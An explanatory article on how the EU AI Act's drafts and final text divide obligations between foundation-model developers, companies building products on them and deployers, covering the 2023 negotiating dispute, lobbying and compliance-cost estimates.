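# Foundation-model developers or the companies building on them: who bears the EU AI Act's obligations

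## Which companies could the Act hold responsible, and what did the early drafts say?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the European Parliament then each wrote their own version before negotiating a common text. Those negotiations nearly failed in late 2023 over whether the law should put duties on the companies that develop large, adaptable AI models, or only on the companies that turn such models into products and use them. In 2023 most people called these models foundation models. The final Act calls them general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

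### One model, three companies

Suppose a developer trains a large language model and sells access to it over the internet. A software firm uses that access to build a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. A supermarket chain buys the tool and uses it to decide whom to interview.

The Act calls the developer the provider of a GPAI model. The software firm is the provider of an AI system because it puts a product on the market under its own name. It is also a downstream provider because that product contains a model, in this case another company's. The supermarket is the deployer because it uses an AI system under its own authority. One company can hold several of these roles at once. For example, a developer that sells its own chatbot is the provider of both the model and the system.

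The early drafts called the supermarket the "user", and the European Parliament changed the term to "deployer" in June 2023. But in that year's debate, people often used "deployer" to mean the software firm, so a demand to regulate "deployers rather than developers" could be about the software firm, the supermarket or both. "User" was just as ambiguous. A briefing by the law firm Sidley, *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), put "users of foundation AI models" outside Parliament's new rules for models, and a company that builds on a model is also a user in that sense.

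The job titles rest on a distinction between a model and a system. The model is the trained component, which takes in text and produces text. The system is the working product, which combines the model with an interface, instructions, filters and the applicants' files. A language model alone does not rank applicants. But if it has learned from its training data to mark down women's CVs, the software firm's tool will probably do so too, and the firm may be unable to find out why.

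### Why a model with no single purpose was a problem

The European Commission drafted a law that regulated AI systems according to their use, which its *Explanatory Memorandum* calls a risk-based approach. The Commission proposed to ban uses that carried an unacceptable risk. Companies could sell systems for high-risk uses only after meeting a list of requirements and passing a conformity assessment, a check made before sale. All other systems would face light transparency duties or none. A system counted as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside check, such as certain machinery, or if it was meant for a use listed in an annex, such as recruitment.

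The deciding factor was the system's "intended purpose", the use that the provider specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The Commission took the concept from product-safety law, where it works well enough because the maker of a circular saw, for example, knows what the saw is for, can test it for that use, and can take responsibility for the result.

The requirements also depended on the system's intended purpose. A provider would have had to test its system against measures suited to that purpose. Its training data would have had to represent the people on whom it meant the system to be used, and fit the geographical, behavioural or functional setting. The software firm can apply these requirements because its tool is meant for applicants to shop jobs in, say, Belgium. The developer's model also translates letters, writes computer code and summarises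 court judgments, so the developer has no single population to represent or setting to test in. By the draft's logic, a model without a particular purpose was not high-risk.

But if the software firm had borne all the obligations, it would have had to vouch for training data it had never seen and design choices it had no part in. The later drafts are different attempts to deal with the fact that one company knows how the model will be used while another controls the model.

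### April 2021: the product's maker carries nearly everything

The Commission's proposal would have placed almost all the duties on the software firm. As provider of a high-risk system, it would have had to manage risks, govern its data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It would also have had to run a quality management system, register the tool in an EU database and correct it if it didn't meet the requirements. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the firm would have carried out the conformity assessment itself. The supermarket would have had far fewer duties: following the instructions, monitoring the tool's performance and keeping records.

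The developer would have had no specific obligations. A recital, a non-binding passage in a law's preamble that explains the law, listed suppliers of "pre-trained models", along with sellers of software tools and data, among the companies that "should cooperate, as appropriate" with providers and authorities. A developer could still have become the provider of a high-risk system by marketing its own product for recruitment. Its responsibility for that system would then have ended once another company substantially modified it or changed its intended purpose.

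The governments' first response was a draft that explicitly exempted the developer. In the second half of 2021, Slovenia held the Council's rotating six-month presidency, which drafts compromise texts for all the governments. It proposed an Article 52a, under which putting a general-purpose AI system on the market would not by itself bring that system under the Act. Whoever built the system into a product with a regulated purpose, with or without modifying it, would count as the provider. In the example, the software firm would again be the provider, this time under an explicit rule.

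### May 2022: a French draft puts duties on developers

France took over the presidency in January 2022. As Open Future noted in *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the French text deleted the Slovenian wording and extended the law to those general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems". The text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), dates from 13 May and consists mainly of three new articles, 4a to 4c.

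Article 4b took five of the requirements for high-risk systems and applied them directly to the developer:

- risk management;
- data governance;
- technical documentation;
- instructions for use;
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Logging and human oversight stayed with the company further down the chain, which makes sense because both depend on how somebody uses the product. Because the developer's system had no set purpose, the drafters required the developer to read "intended purpose" in the requirements as meaning "possible use" as a high-risk system or as part of one.

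The developer would have had to assess its own conformity, keep its documentation available to the authorities for ten years, and give the software firm the information it needed to comply, with protection for trade secrets. These duties would have applied even if the developer released only a pre-trained model for customers to fine-tune (train further for their own task). Releasing the model as open source would not have taken it outside the definition either. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt from all of Article 4b, so the obligations would have applied to large developers.

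The French draft placed direct statutory duties on model developers, yet in the autumn of 2023 France led the governments that opposed binding duties on them. A presidency drafts on behalf of all member states, so the text is weak evidence of what the French government itself wanted in 2022. It does show that a French-led compromise included such duties well before the 2023 dispute. The drafters may also have had less powerful technology in mind, since their examples of general-purpose functions were image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation.

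In September 2022, trade associations led by BSA, which lobbies for Microsoft and other software companies, urged the EU institutions to drop the provisions on general-purpose AI. They argued that risk comes from a particular use, so the duties should fall on whoever chose that use. They also argued that burdening the makers of general tools would hurt open-source development and slow the adoption of AI in Europe.

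### December 2022: duties deferred, and a way out

Ministers adopted the Council's negotiating position on 6 December 2022, under the Czech presidency. That text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), kept Articles 4a to 4c but expanded the developer's duties from the five requirements in the French draft to the whole chapter on high-risk systems. None of those requirements would have applied, however, until the Commission adopted implementing acts, which are detailed rules made under a law with the member states' involvement. The Commission would have had up to 18 months after the Act's entry into force to adopt these acts, which were to "specify and adapt" the requirements in light of technical feasibility and market structure.

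The Council had agreed that developers should have obligations but left most of the details to later implementing acts. In its covering note, the Council said it chose this procedure so that member states would "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied. The main exception was the duty to give downstream providers the information they needed, which did not depend on the implementing acts.

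Article 4c exempted a developer from all its duties under Article 4b if its instructions, or other information supplied with the system, expressly ruled out every high-risk use. The French draft had already contained much the same exemption. In the example, the developer adds a line to its documentation that forbids the use of its model in recruitment, credit scoring and every other high-risk area. It then does not even have the duty to inform. If the software firm builds its CV tool anyway, it has all the obligations of a provider of a high-risk system and cannot claim the developer's help under Article 4b.

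The Council required a developer's exclusion of high-risk uses to be in good faith. The exclusion would not count as justified if the developer had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A developer that learned of misuse had to take necessary and proportionate measures against it, depending on its scale and seriousness. The December text was stricter on this point than the French version, which had demanded action only on "statistically significant trends" of misuse.

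The scope of the exemption depended on the phrase "sufficient reasons", which the article does not define. A strict reading would have excluded any developer with many business customers, since ranking CVs is an obvious use of a language model. On a generous reading, a developer could have qualified with one sentence in its terms of use. The strict reading fits the words better, but a developer's lawyers would have had every incentive to argue for the generous one, and authorities would have had to prove what the developer had reason to expect.

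### June 2023: Parliament regulates the model itself

National ambassadors settled the Council's text on 18 November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Parliament was still drafting its position, which it adopted on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's summary of the file.

The Council had covered general-purpose systems that might end up in a high-risk use, and defined them by what the provider intended them to do. The European Parliament instead covered foundation models before anyone built them into a product. It defined them by how they were made and what they could do, as models "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*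 (2023), a note to ambassadors later that year, described the two approaches as aimed at different parts of the value chain but apparently driven by the same concerns.

Parliament's new Article 28b gave every provider of a foundation model a set of duties to meet before release:

- identify, reduce and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remain;
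- use only datasets under appropriate data governance, with checks for bias and for the suitability of sources;
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity, and test for them with independent experts;
- reduce energy use and waste, once standards for this existed, and make consumption measurable;
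- write technical documentation and instructions that allow downstream providers to meet their own obligations;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in the EU database.

Providers of models used to generate text, images, audio or video also had to tell people they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data. These duties also applied to a company that adapted someone else's foundation model into a generative product, so the software firm would have had them too if it had adapted the model to write job advertisements.

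For the developer in the example, the biggest change from the Council's text was that the customer's purpose no longer mattered. Article 28b had no equivalent of the Article 4c exclusion, so banning recruitment in the terms of use would not have exempted the developer, and neither would releasing the model as open source. Unlike the Council's text, however, Article 28b did not require developers to carry out a formal conformity assessment. Parliament explained in its recitals that expertise in assessing such models was lacking and that methods of outside auditing were still being developed. It also stated there that the new duties did not make foundation models high-risk systems.

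Parliament justified all this by the downstream provider's "lack of control over the foundation model's development" and the resulting imbalance of power. The software firm would still have had to meet all the high-risk obligations, but with more help. If it built the model directly into a high-risk system, the developer would have had to provide documentation and any technical access or other assistance the firm needed to comply. If the developer sold access as a service, a recital envisaged cooperation for as long as the service ran. A separate article would have protected small companies and start-ups from unfair contract terms imposed by a stronger supplier, including terms that shifted the Act's penalties onto them.

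The supermarket's obligations grew as well. To the extent that it controlled the tool, it had to assign competent, properly trained people to oversee it. Parliament also wanted it to assess the effects on applicants' fundamental rights before using the tool, reasoning that deployers are "best placed to understand" how a system will work in practice.

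## Why did negotiators disagree in late 2023, and how did they settle?

After Parliament's vote in June 2023, Parliament, the Council and the Commission began trilogues, the closed negotiations on a law's final text. Parliament's Article 28b and the Council's Article 4c would both have placed some duties on model developers, but only Article 4c gave developers a way to avoid them. The negotiators seemed to be debating how much to require of developers. Then, in November, the governments of France, Germany and Italy reopened the question of whether the law should bind foundation-model developers at all.

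### One flaw, many products

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) argued in detail for placing obligations on developers. The institute, an independent research body based in London and Brussels, argued that errors in a foundation model can spread quickly to the products built on it. In the recruitment example, a model that marks down women's CVs would distort the supermarket's hiring tool and every other hiring tool built on that model. The developer could fix the flaw once for all of them. Otherwise, each downstream firm would have to find it independently, and the institute said these firms lacked the resources, access and ability to deal with all such risks.

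The institute therefore wanted Article 28b in full, along with further requirements. Before release, an accredited outside body would assess the developer's quality management and documentation, with full access to the model and its data. The institute cited research on auditing to argue that companies check themselves badly and that auditors they hire do little better. Developers would also have to release their models in stages and notify regulators when they began a large training run.

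Parliament had left out a conformity assessment because too few people knew how to carry one out. The institute replied that regulators could borrow outside experts at first, and that developers should bear the burden of proof because they knew the technology best. That deals with the shortage of assessors, but an assessor also needs an agreed measure of "safe enough" before failing a model, and in 2023 no technical standards for Article 28b existed. The institute wanted a new EU body to develop such measures, which would have taken time.

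It also opposed any general exemption for open-source models, because the duties might then fall on a small firm that fine-tunes a free model. Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* asked lawmakers instead to tailor Article 28b to open development. The two positions were closer than they sounded, because the institute would have let the AI Office, the central regulator that Parliament had proposed, grant partial exemptions to models built for public benefit, though not to companies that give models away for commercial reasons. But the institute wanted Article 4c removed entirely, so that developers could not shed responsibility with "a standard legal disclaimer".

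### Small firms and dominant developers

Companies that build on models had their own reasons for wanting the duties to fall on model developers. In 2022 the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which says it represents 45,000 small and medium-sized technology companies, reviewed the high-risk requirements in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*. According to the paper, a small firm that rents access to a model has no source data to govern and cannot write full technical documentation. Nor can it build accuracy and robustness into somebody else's model, or guarantee that the developer managed risk and quality properly. The alliance concluded that such firms would depend entirely on the developer's good faith.

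That is close to the Ada Lovelace Institute's reasoning, but the alliance drew a narrower conclusion from it. In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, published just before the December talks, the alliance asked for outside conformity assessment of "very large" models only and welcomed deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized developers. Its president, Oliver Grün, said that lawmakers should regulate applications according to risk, and models only "if they dominate the market". The alliance wanted to define dominance using thresholds modelled on those in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. These thresholds would cover computing power and the numbers of end users and business users.

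The position suits an association whose members might build on large models or develop smaller ones. But user numbers measure a developer's reach and bargaining power, and a little-used European model can mark down women's CVs just as a popular American one can. The alliance's own 2022 argument implies that a software firm building on the European model needs the same documentation, and relief for the developer would leave that firm without it. The alliance could fairly answer that a small supplier has less power to refuse its customers, and that a flaw in its model reaches fewer people.

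Not every small firm wanted developers regulated. For *What does the EU's AI Act mean for Europe's SMEs?*, Bathke (2023) interviewed Martin Ragan, co-founder of the Slovak start-up Cequence.io, which sells a chatbot that searches contracts. Ragan's product relies on a foundation model, yet he leaned towards the three governments' position. He feared that while a European company waited for regulators to approve a new model, an American competitor could copy the idea and take the market.

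### The three governments' non-paper

On 18 November, Italy, France and Germany circulated a non-paper, an informal position document, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, starts from the premise that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems "rather than in the technology itself". The three governments accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems but opposed "un-tested norms" for the models inside them, proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

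The mandatory part was the model card, a technical description that each developer would have to write and make available. The governments suggested that it cover the number of parameters, the intended use, the model's limitations, the results of bias studies, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer to this body, which would make suspected violations public.

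The governments proposed an initial observation period without sanctions. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency commitments and failed to correct the breaches, a sanction system "could then be set up" after an impact assessment, but the governments did not commit to creating one.

The governments accepted that the software firm needs information from the developer, and they wanted the developer to supply it in the model card. But if the card left out the bias results, the firm could complain and the developer would face bad publicity, while the firm would still have to meet all the high-risk duties. Luciano Floridi and other academics made a related objection in the AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), an open letter to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz. They argued that codes of conduct reward companies that put no effort into them,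 at the expense of those that do.

The German AI Association (2023), whose more than 400 members both develop and apply AI, was an ally of the three governments but conceded much of this. It agreed with them that the Act should concentrate on high-risk applications, but warned that without sufficient documentation, downstream companies would face a liability risk "that they cannot adequately manage". It expected some of these companies to give up on the technology, so that European developers would lose customers, and others to turn to developers rich enough to cover their customers' legal liability. The association therefore supported obligations on developers towards the firms that integrate their models, provided the list was short and clear.

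The governments also rejected a "two-tier approach", with heavier duties for the most powerful models, but gave no reason in the non-paper. According to a Reuters story that Euronews published as *EU AI Act*, they feared that if the rules bound only the big, mostly American providers, customers would trust smaller European providers less and buy elsewhere, despite the apparent advantage of being exempt. Reuters attributed the idea of binding only the big providers to Parliament, although Article 28b covered developers of every size.

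The worry is reasonable, since a hospital or a bank may well prefer a supplier that meets the stricter standard. But it fits poorly with a code without penalties, because a customer who distrusts lightly regulated suppliers has little reason to trust a promise that nobody enforces.

### Is a model like a programming language?

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French start-up Mistral, argued more sharply for regulating applications. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Mensch compared a foundation model with C, a widely used programming language. Criminals write malware in C, he argued, but lawmakers ban the malware rather than regulate C. Mensch called the model an "engine" and said that nobody can regulate an engine "devoid of usage".

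The comparison with C works for deliberate misuse, because a person who uses a general tool to commit fraud is responsible for the fraud, and the toolmaker cannot test for every crime. It works much less well for defects. If a hiring tool written in C marks down women, somebody at the software firm wrote the rule that does it, and a colleague can find and delete it. The firm has no such rule to delete if the bias comes from a language model, because nobody there wrote one.

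The comparison has limits even for misuse. A programming language contains no knowledge of how to write malware, whereas a model may have learned a lot about it. The engine is also an awkward example, because EU law already requires manufacturers to get emissions approval for engines for diggers and other off-road machines before anyone installs them.

Mensch's argument supports leaving use-specific duties with the software firm, but it isn't a reason to exempt the developer from documenting the training data, testing for known flaws and passing on the results. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023) called it "myopic" to put all the burdens on application developers, because model providers often have the bargaining power to shape the contracts.

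### Aleph Alpha's two positions

Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known developer of language models, took a milder position in public. On 24 October it signed the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with an industry association and two other companies. The signatories did not oppose tiers as such, and they accepted documentation and internal red-teaming for all models. Under their proposal, a developer that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have had no further obligations, while one that kept its model closed would have needed regular red-teaming by outside testers before release and independent audits afterwards.

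That was much more than the three governments would ask for less than four weeks later. Yet in lobbying papers obtained by the German watchdog LobbyControl, Aleph Alpha insisted that lawmakers regulate only the application of models, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The October statement may have been a fallback, since its signatories offered it as "a possible middle ground".

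They would not accept a tier defined by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, used in training. They thought this number showed only that a model was large, and saw no correlation with its capabilities. This goes too far, because developers pay for more computation largely to get more capable models. They also objected, more soundly, that lawmakers would constantly have to update a fixed threshold as the technology improved.

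### What would the duties have cost?

Much of the case against Article 28b was about cost. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, 150 European companies signed an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, which warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" for those developing and implementing foundation models. Stanford CRFM asked developers who complained of cost to say which items were especially onerous, then estimated the cost of its own list of 16 disclosures, drawn mostly from Parliament's transparency rules. It judged that 13 would cost very little because developers already hold the information, while describing the data sources, summarising the data and reporting risks would cost somewhat more. The researchers left out legal costs, which matter most for the data disclosures, and said they could not confidently estimate the cost of the heavier duties they proposed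 for high-impact models.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) did put a price on the main duties in Article 28b. The Future Society, a non-profit that favoured strict rules, estimated that compliance would take between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The higher percentage belongs to the smallest models it considered, those trained with 10^24 FLOP. For such a model it assumed:

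- about €362,500 for five extra staff over three months, at San Francisco salaries;
- about €101,000 for outside evaluation;
- €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

That makes roughly €824,000, against a total investment of €61 million.

The percentages are a poor guide to the burden on the companies at the centre of the dispute. The Future Society listed six private developers with models of that size or larger, none of them European, and based its labour costs on OpenAI's. Mistral had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, so the same bill would have taken less than 1% of its money. But Mistral had only about 20 employees, and adding five more for three months would have increased its staff by roughly a quarter. The estimate also left out any delay to a product's release. The estimate makes it hard to believe that Article 28b would have shut European developers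 out of the market, but it doesn't show that the burden on them was negligible.

Opponents of the Act had an older and much larger estimate of €31 billion over five years. It came from a study by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, which Mueller presented in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. The study also put the cost for a small or medium-sized company deploying one high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS (2021), a Brussels research institute whose cost analysis the Center had used, replied that the total "grossly exaggerates" the cost, partly because the Center had assumed that no company already met any of the requirements. Both of the Center's figures concern the Commission's first draft, which gave model developers no specific duties. The €400,000 is what a company further down the chain might pay, so it supports DIGITAL SME's argument at least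 as much as Mistral's.

### From the October outline to the December deal

Spain, which then held the Council presidency, circulated an outline before the trilogue of 24 October. It proposed transparency duties for all foundation models, more for "very capable" ones, and a separate category for general-purpose systems with very many users. In papers obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft asked lawmakers to cover only the most capable models, while Google wanted them to reject the tier for advanced models. Google (2023) argued that the rules should remain voluntary because technical solutions were still "nascent and experimental".

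*Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) reports that the trilogue went well enough for a tiered law to seem within reach. On 5 November the Spanish presidency proposed a draft that would require every developer to document its model and show that it respected copyright. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. The negotiators still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself.

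A few days later the Spanish presidency lost the governments' backing when France, Germany and Italy spoke against any regulation of foundation models in a Council working group. On 10 November Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting because the presidency no longer had a clear mandate, as Table.Media reported in *AI Act* (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have given the Act a "0% or 10% chance".

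The non-paper followed eight days later. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) quoted an anonymous Parliament official who called the non-paper "a declaration of war". The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, and any four governments representing more than 35% of it can block a law in the Council. Table.Media concluded on 21 November that the Spanish presidency had no prospect of the majority it needed for binding rules on models.

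The Commission had proposed a compromise draft on 19 November. It replaced the term "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models" and kept two tiers, with computing power as the initial test for the upper one. It also included the model card from the non-paper and added non-binding codes of practice that developers could follow to show compliance. Parliament's side thought the draft was weak, but it became the basis for the talks.

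Outside groups lobbied on both sides. On 23 November about thirty digital-industry organisations wrote that the concept of a "high-impact" model "cannot be measured", according to Agence Europe's *Thirty organisations insist on need to base approach to legislation* (2023). The AI4People letter came three days later. On 28 November another group of experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be "a historic failure". The political scientist Jascha Bareis quoted their warning in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023).

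By 6 December the negotiators had a text close to a settlement, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*. It gave every model provider binding duties to document the model, inform downstream providers, respect copyright law and summarise the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would be presumed to pose such a risk. The Commission could change that threshold later, which partly met the objection that it would become outdated. On The Future Society's list, only OpenAI and, provisionally, the American company Inflection exceeded the threshold. Open-source models were exempt from the documentation duties unless they posed a systemic risk.

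The text kept the three governments' two instruments but changed their roles. Providers could use a code of practice to show that they met their legal duties, but it did not replace those duties. The model card, the only mandatory element in the non-paper, now appeared only in a footnote, where the drafters suggested mentioning it in a recital as one possible format. The text did not include the outside conformity assessment that the Ada Lovelace Institute and DIGITAL SME had wanted, or an exemption like the one in Article 4c.

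The last trilogue began on 6 December. By early the next morning the negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose AI, according to the IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. They took longer to settle police use of AI, and agreed on the whole Act on the night of 8 to 9 December.

### Did Mistral and Aleph Alpha tip the outcome?

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" against stronger duties. Its evidence of access is solid. Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Scholz and the ministers for economic and digital affairs. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's August retreat as a guest. The company spent little on lobbying, declaring €30,001 to €40,000 for 2023 and the equivalent of about a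 third of one full-time employee in the lobby register of the German parliament, the Bundestag (2025).

Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. He later told an inquiry of the Assemblée nationale, under oath, that he had co-founded Mistral. In government he had called for more regulation, but in 2023 he helped launch the 150-company letter and wrote that the rules for foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former government colleagues, yet he sat with Mensch on a government advisory committee on generative AI.

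The group also suspects that Mistral did the "dirty work" of larger American companies, whose own lobbying had reportedly waned by the end. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. After Microsoft's president said the talks had taken "some months of work", Bertuzzi (2024) found in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying. The overlap does not show that Mistral acted on Microsoft's behalf, and Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules.

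Both chief executives welcomed the result. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis credited "a lot of work" with improving it "on the finish line". These remarks show that the companies sought changes and liked what they got. It is harder to establish whether the governments would have acted differently without them. Paris and Berlin had their own industrial reasons for wanting a European competitor to OpenAI, and their refusal of any tiers went further than Aleph Alpha's public statement. The most direct testimony of company influence comes from Stanislas Polu, founder of the French start-up Dust. He attended a dinner with President Macron to which Mistral was also invited, and later wrote that he had said something one week and seen Macron make an announcement based on it the next.

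## Who owes what under the Act as adopted?

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689 and amended it in July 2026 through a second law, the AI Omnibus. The Act keeps the structure of the December 2023 deal, with one set of duties for GPAI models and another for high-risk AI systems.

In the recruitment example, the developer trained its language model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the software firm has ten employees. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, so the firm is the provider of a high-risk system. The developer's duties already apply, while the high-risk duties of the other two start in December 2027.

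| | Developer | Software firm | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Provider of a GPAI model | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Deployer |
| Main articles | 53 | 8 to 17 | 26 |
| Before sale or use | Document the model; adopt a copyright policy | Manage risks; check data quality; document and test the tool; run a quality management system; assess conformity; register the tool | Assign competent, trained people to oversee the tool |
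| Information for others | Documentation for firms that build on the model; public summary of the training content | Instructions for the supermarket | Notice to applicants and affected staff |
| If something goes wrong | Keep the documentation up to date | Correct or withdraw the tool; report serious incidents | Suspend use; inform the firm and the authorities |

### The developer's four duties

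Every provider of a GPAI model has four main duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, part of its online edition of the amended Act:

- write technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- write separate documentation for companies that intend to build the model into an AI system;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders' opt-outs;
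- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

The second duty matters most to the software firm. Annex XII sets the minimum content of the documentation the firm receives. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this content as covering the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its architecture and parameters, its input and output formats, instructions for integration, and the type, origin and curation of the data.

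The FAQ's list does not include evaluation results, although the documentation for the authorities must. If the developer's tests show that its model ranks women's CVs lower, nothing on the list entitles the firm to that result. The firm would have to rely on the broader wording of Article 53, which requires the documentation for system providers to give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations. A known bias is surely a limitation, so the firm has the better argument. But the same provision protects trade secrets, and the developer makes the initial decision about what to include.

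Unlike Parliament's Article 28b, Article 53 does not require the developer to look for bias or mitigate it. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows model developers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases, but it does not oblige them to do so.

The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out measures that developers can take to meet their duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and, only for models with systemic risk, safety and security. A developer may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard is available. A developer that follows neither the Code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Code offers less legal protection than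 a standard would, because only compliance with a standard creates a presumption that the developer has met the duties the standard covers.

### Models with systemic risk

A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission explains as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also decide to place a model in the tier if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. The example developer's model is at 60% of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply.

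A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue in the notification that the model is less capable than expected for one at the threshold, but the extra duties end only if the Commission accepts the argument.

Article 55 adds four duties to the basic ones. The developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

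The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the Code's Commitment 8, under which a developer must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

The upper tier probably would not help the software firm with its biased model. Harm to fundamental rights can make a risk systemic, and a bias that reaches employers across Europe could be such a harm. But the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, and the developer's model may not be one of them.

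Article 51 doesn't name any developers. Under its definition, companies with the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, belong in the systemic-risk tier whatever their training compute. Mistral's position is uncertain. The classification applies to individual models, so Mistral could owe the Article 55 duties for its largest model and only the basic ones for the rest. Developers must record the computing resources they used in their documentation for the authorities, but Article 53 doesn't require them to publish the figure. The documents Mistral must publish therefore don't have to show whether its models exceed 10^25 FLOP.

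### Building on an open model

Article 53 exempts developers of open-source models from both documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer must also publish the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and information on the model's architecture and use. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory because the weights reveal little about the training data.

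The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the licence condition strictly. The developer may not charge for the model. The licence may require attribution and may require that any redistribution be on comparable terms, but it may not otherwise restrict use. On that reading, a developer whose licence forbids use in recruitment loses the exemption and owes the full documentation. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

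If the software firm builds on a model that does qualify, it has no right under Article 53 to the Annex XII documentation. It can examine the weights and read whatever the developer has published, but it cannot demand integration instructions or more detail than the public summary gives about how the developer selected and cleaned the data. The firm's own duties stay the same, and it cannot avoid them by releasing its tool as open source, because the Act's exclusion for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones.

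Article 25 of the Act partly fills this gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its AI model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully. The rule exempts suppliers of open-source components other than GPAI models. So the developer of an open model owes the firm no standard documentation, but must still reach an agreement with it about the information the firm needs. It's hard to see how this would work for a model that anyone can download, since the developer may not know that the firm exists.

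A commercial developer at least knows its customers, but Article 25 leaves most of the agreement's content to negotiation, in this case between a ten-person company and a much larger supplier. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms. Parliament had wanted to protect small companies against unfair contract terms, but the article has no equivalent protection.

### What stays with the software firm and the supermarket

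The software firm has largely the same duties as under the Commission's 2021 proposal. Article 10, on data, may be the hardest to meet. A high-risk system that uses a trained model must be developed with training, validation and testing data that meet the Act's quality criteria, and the article makes no exception for data that another company collected. The firm is therefore responsible for the developer's data as well. It can ask the developer for information and test the finished tool on its own CVs, but it cannot control how the developer trained the model.

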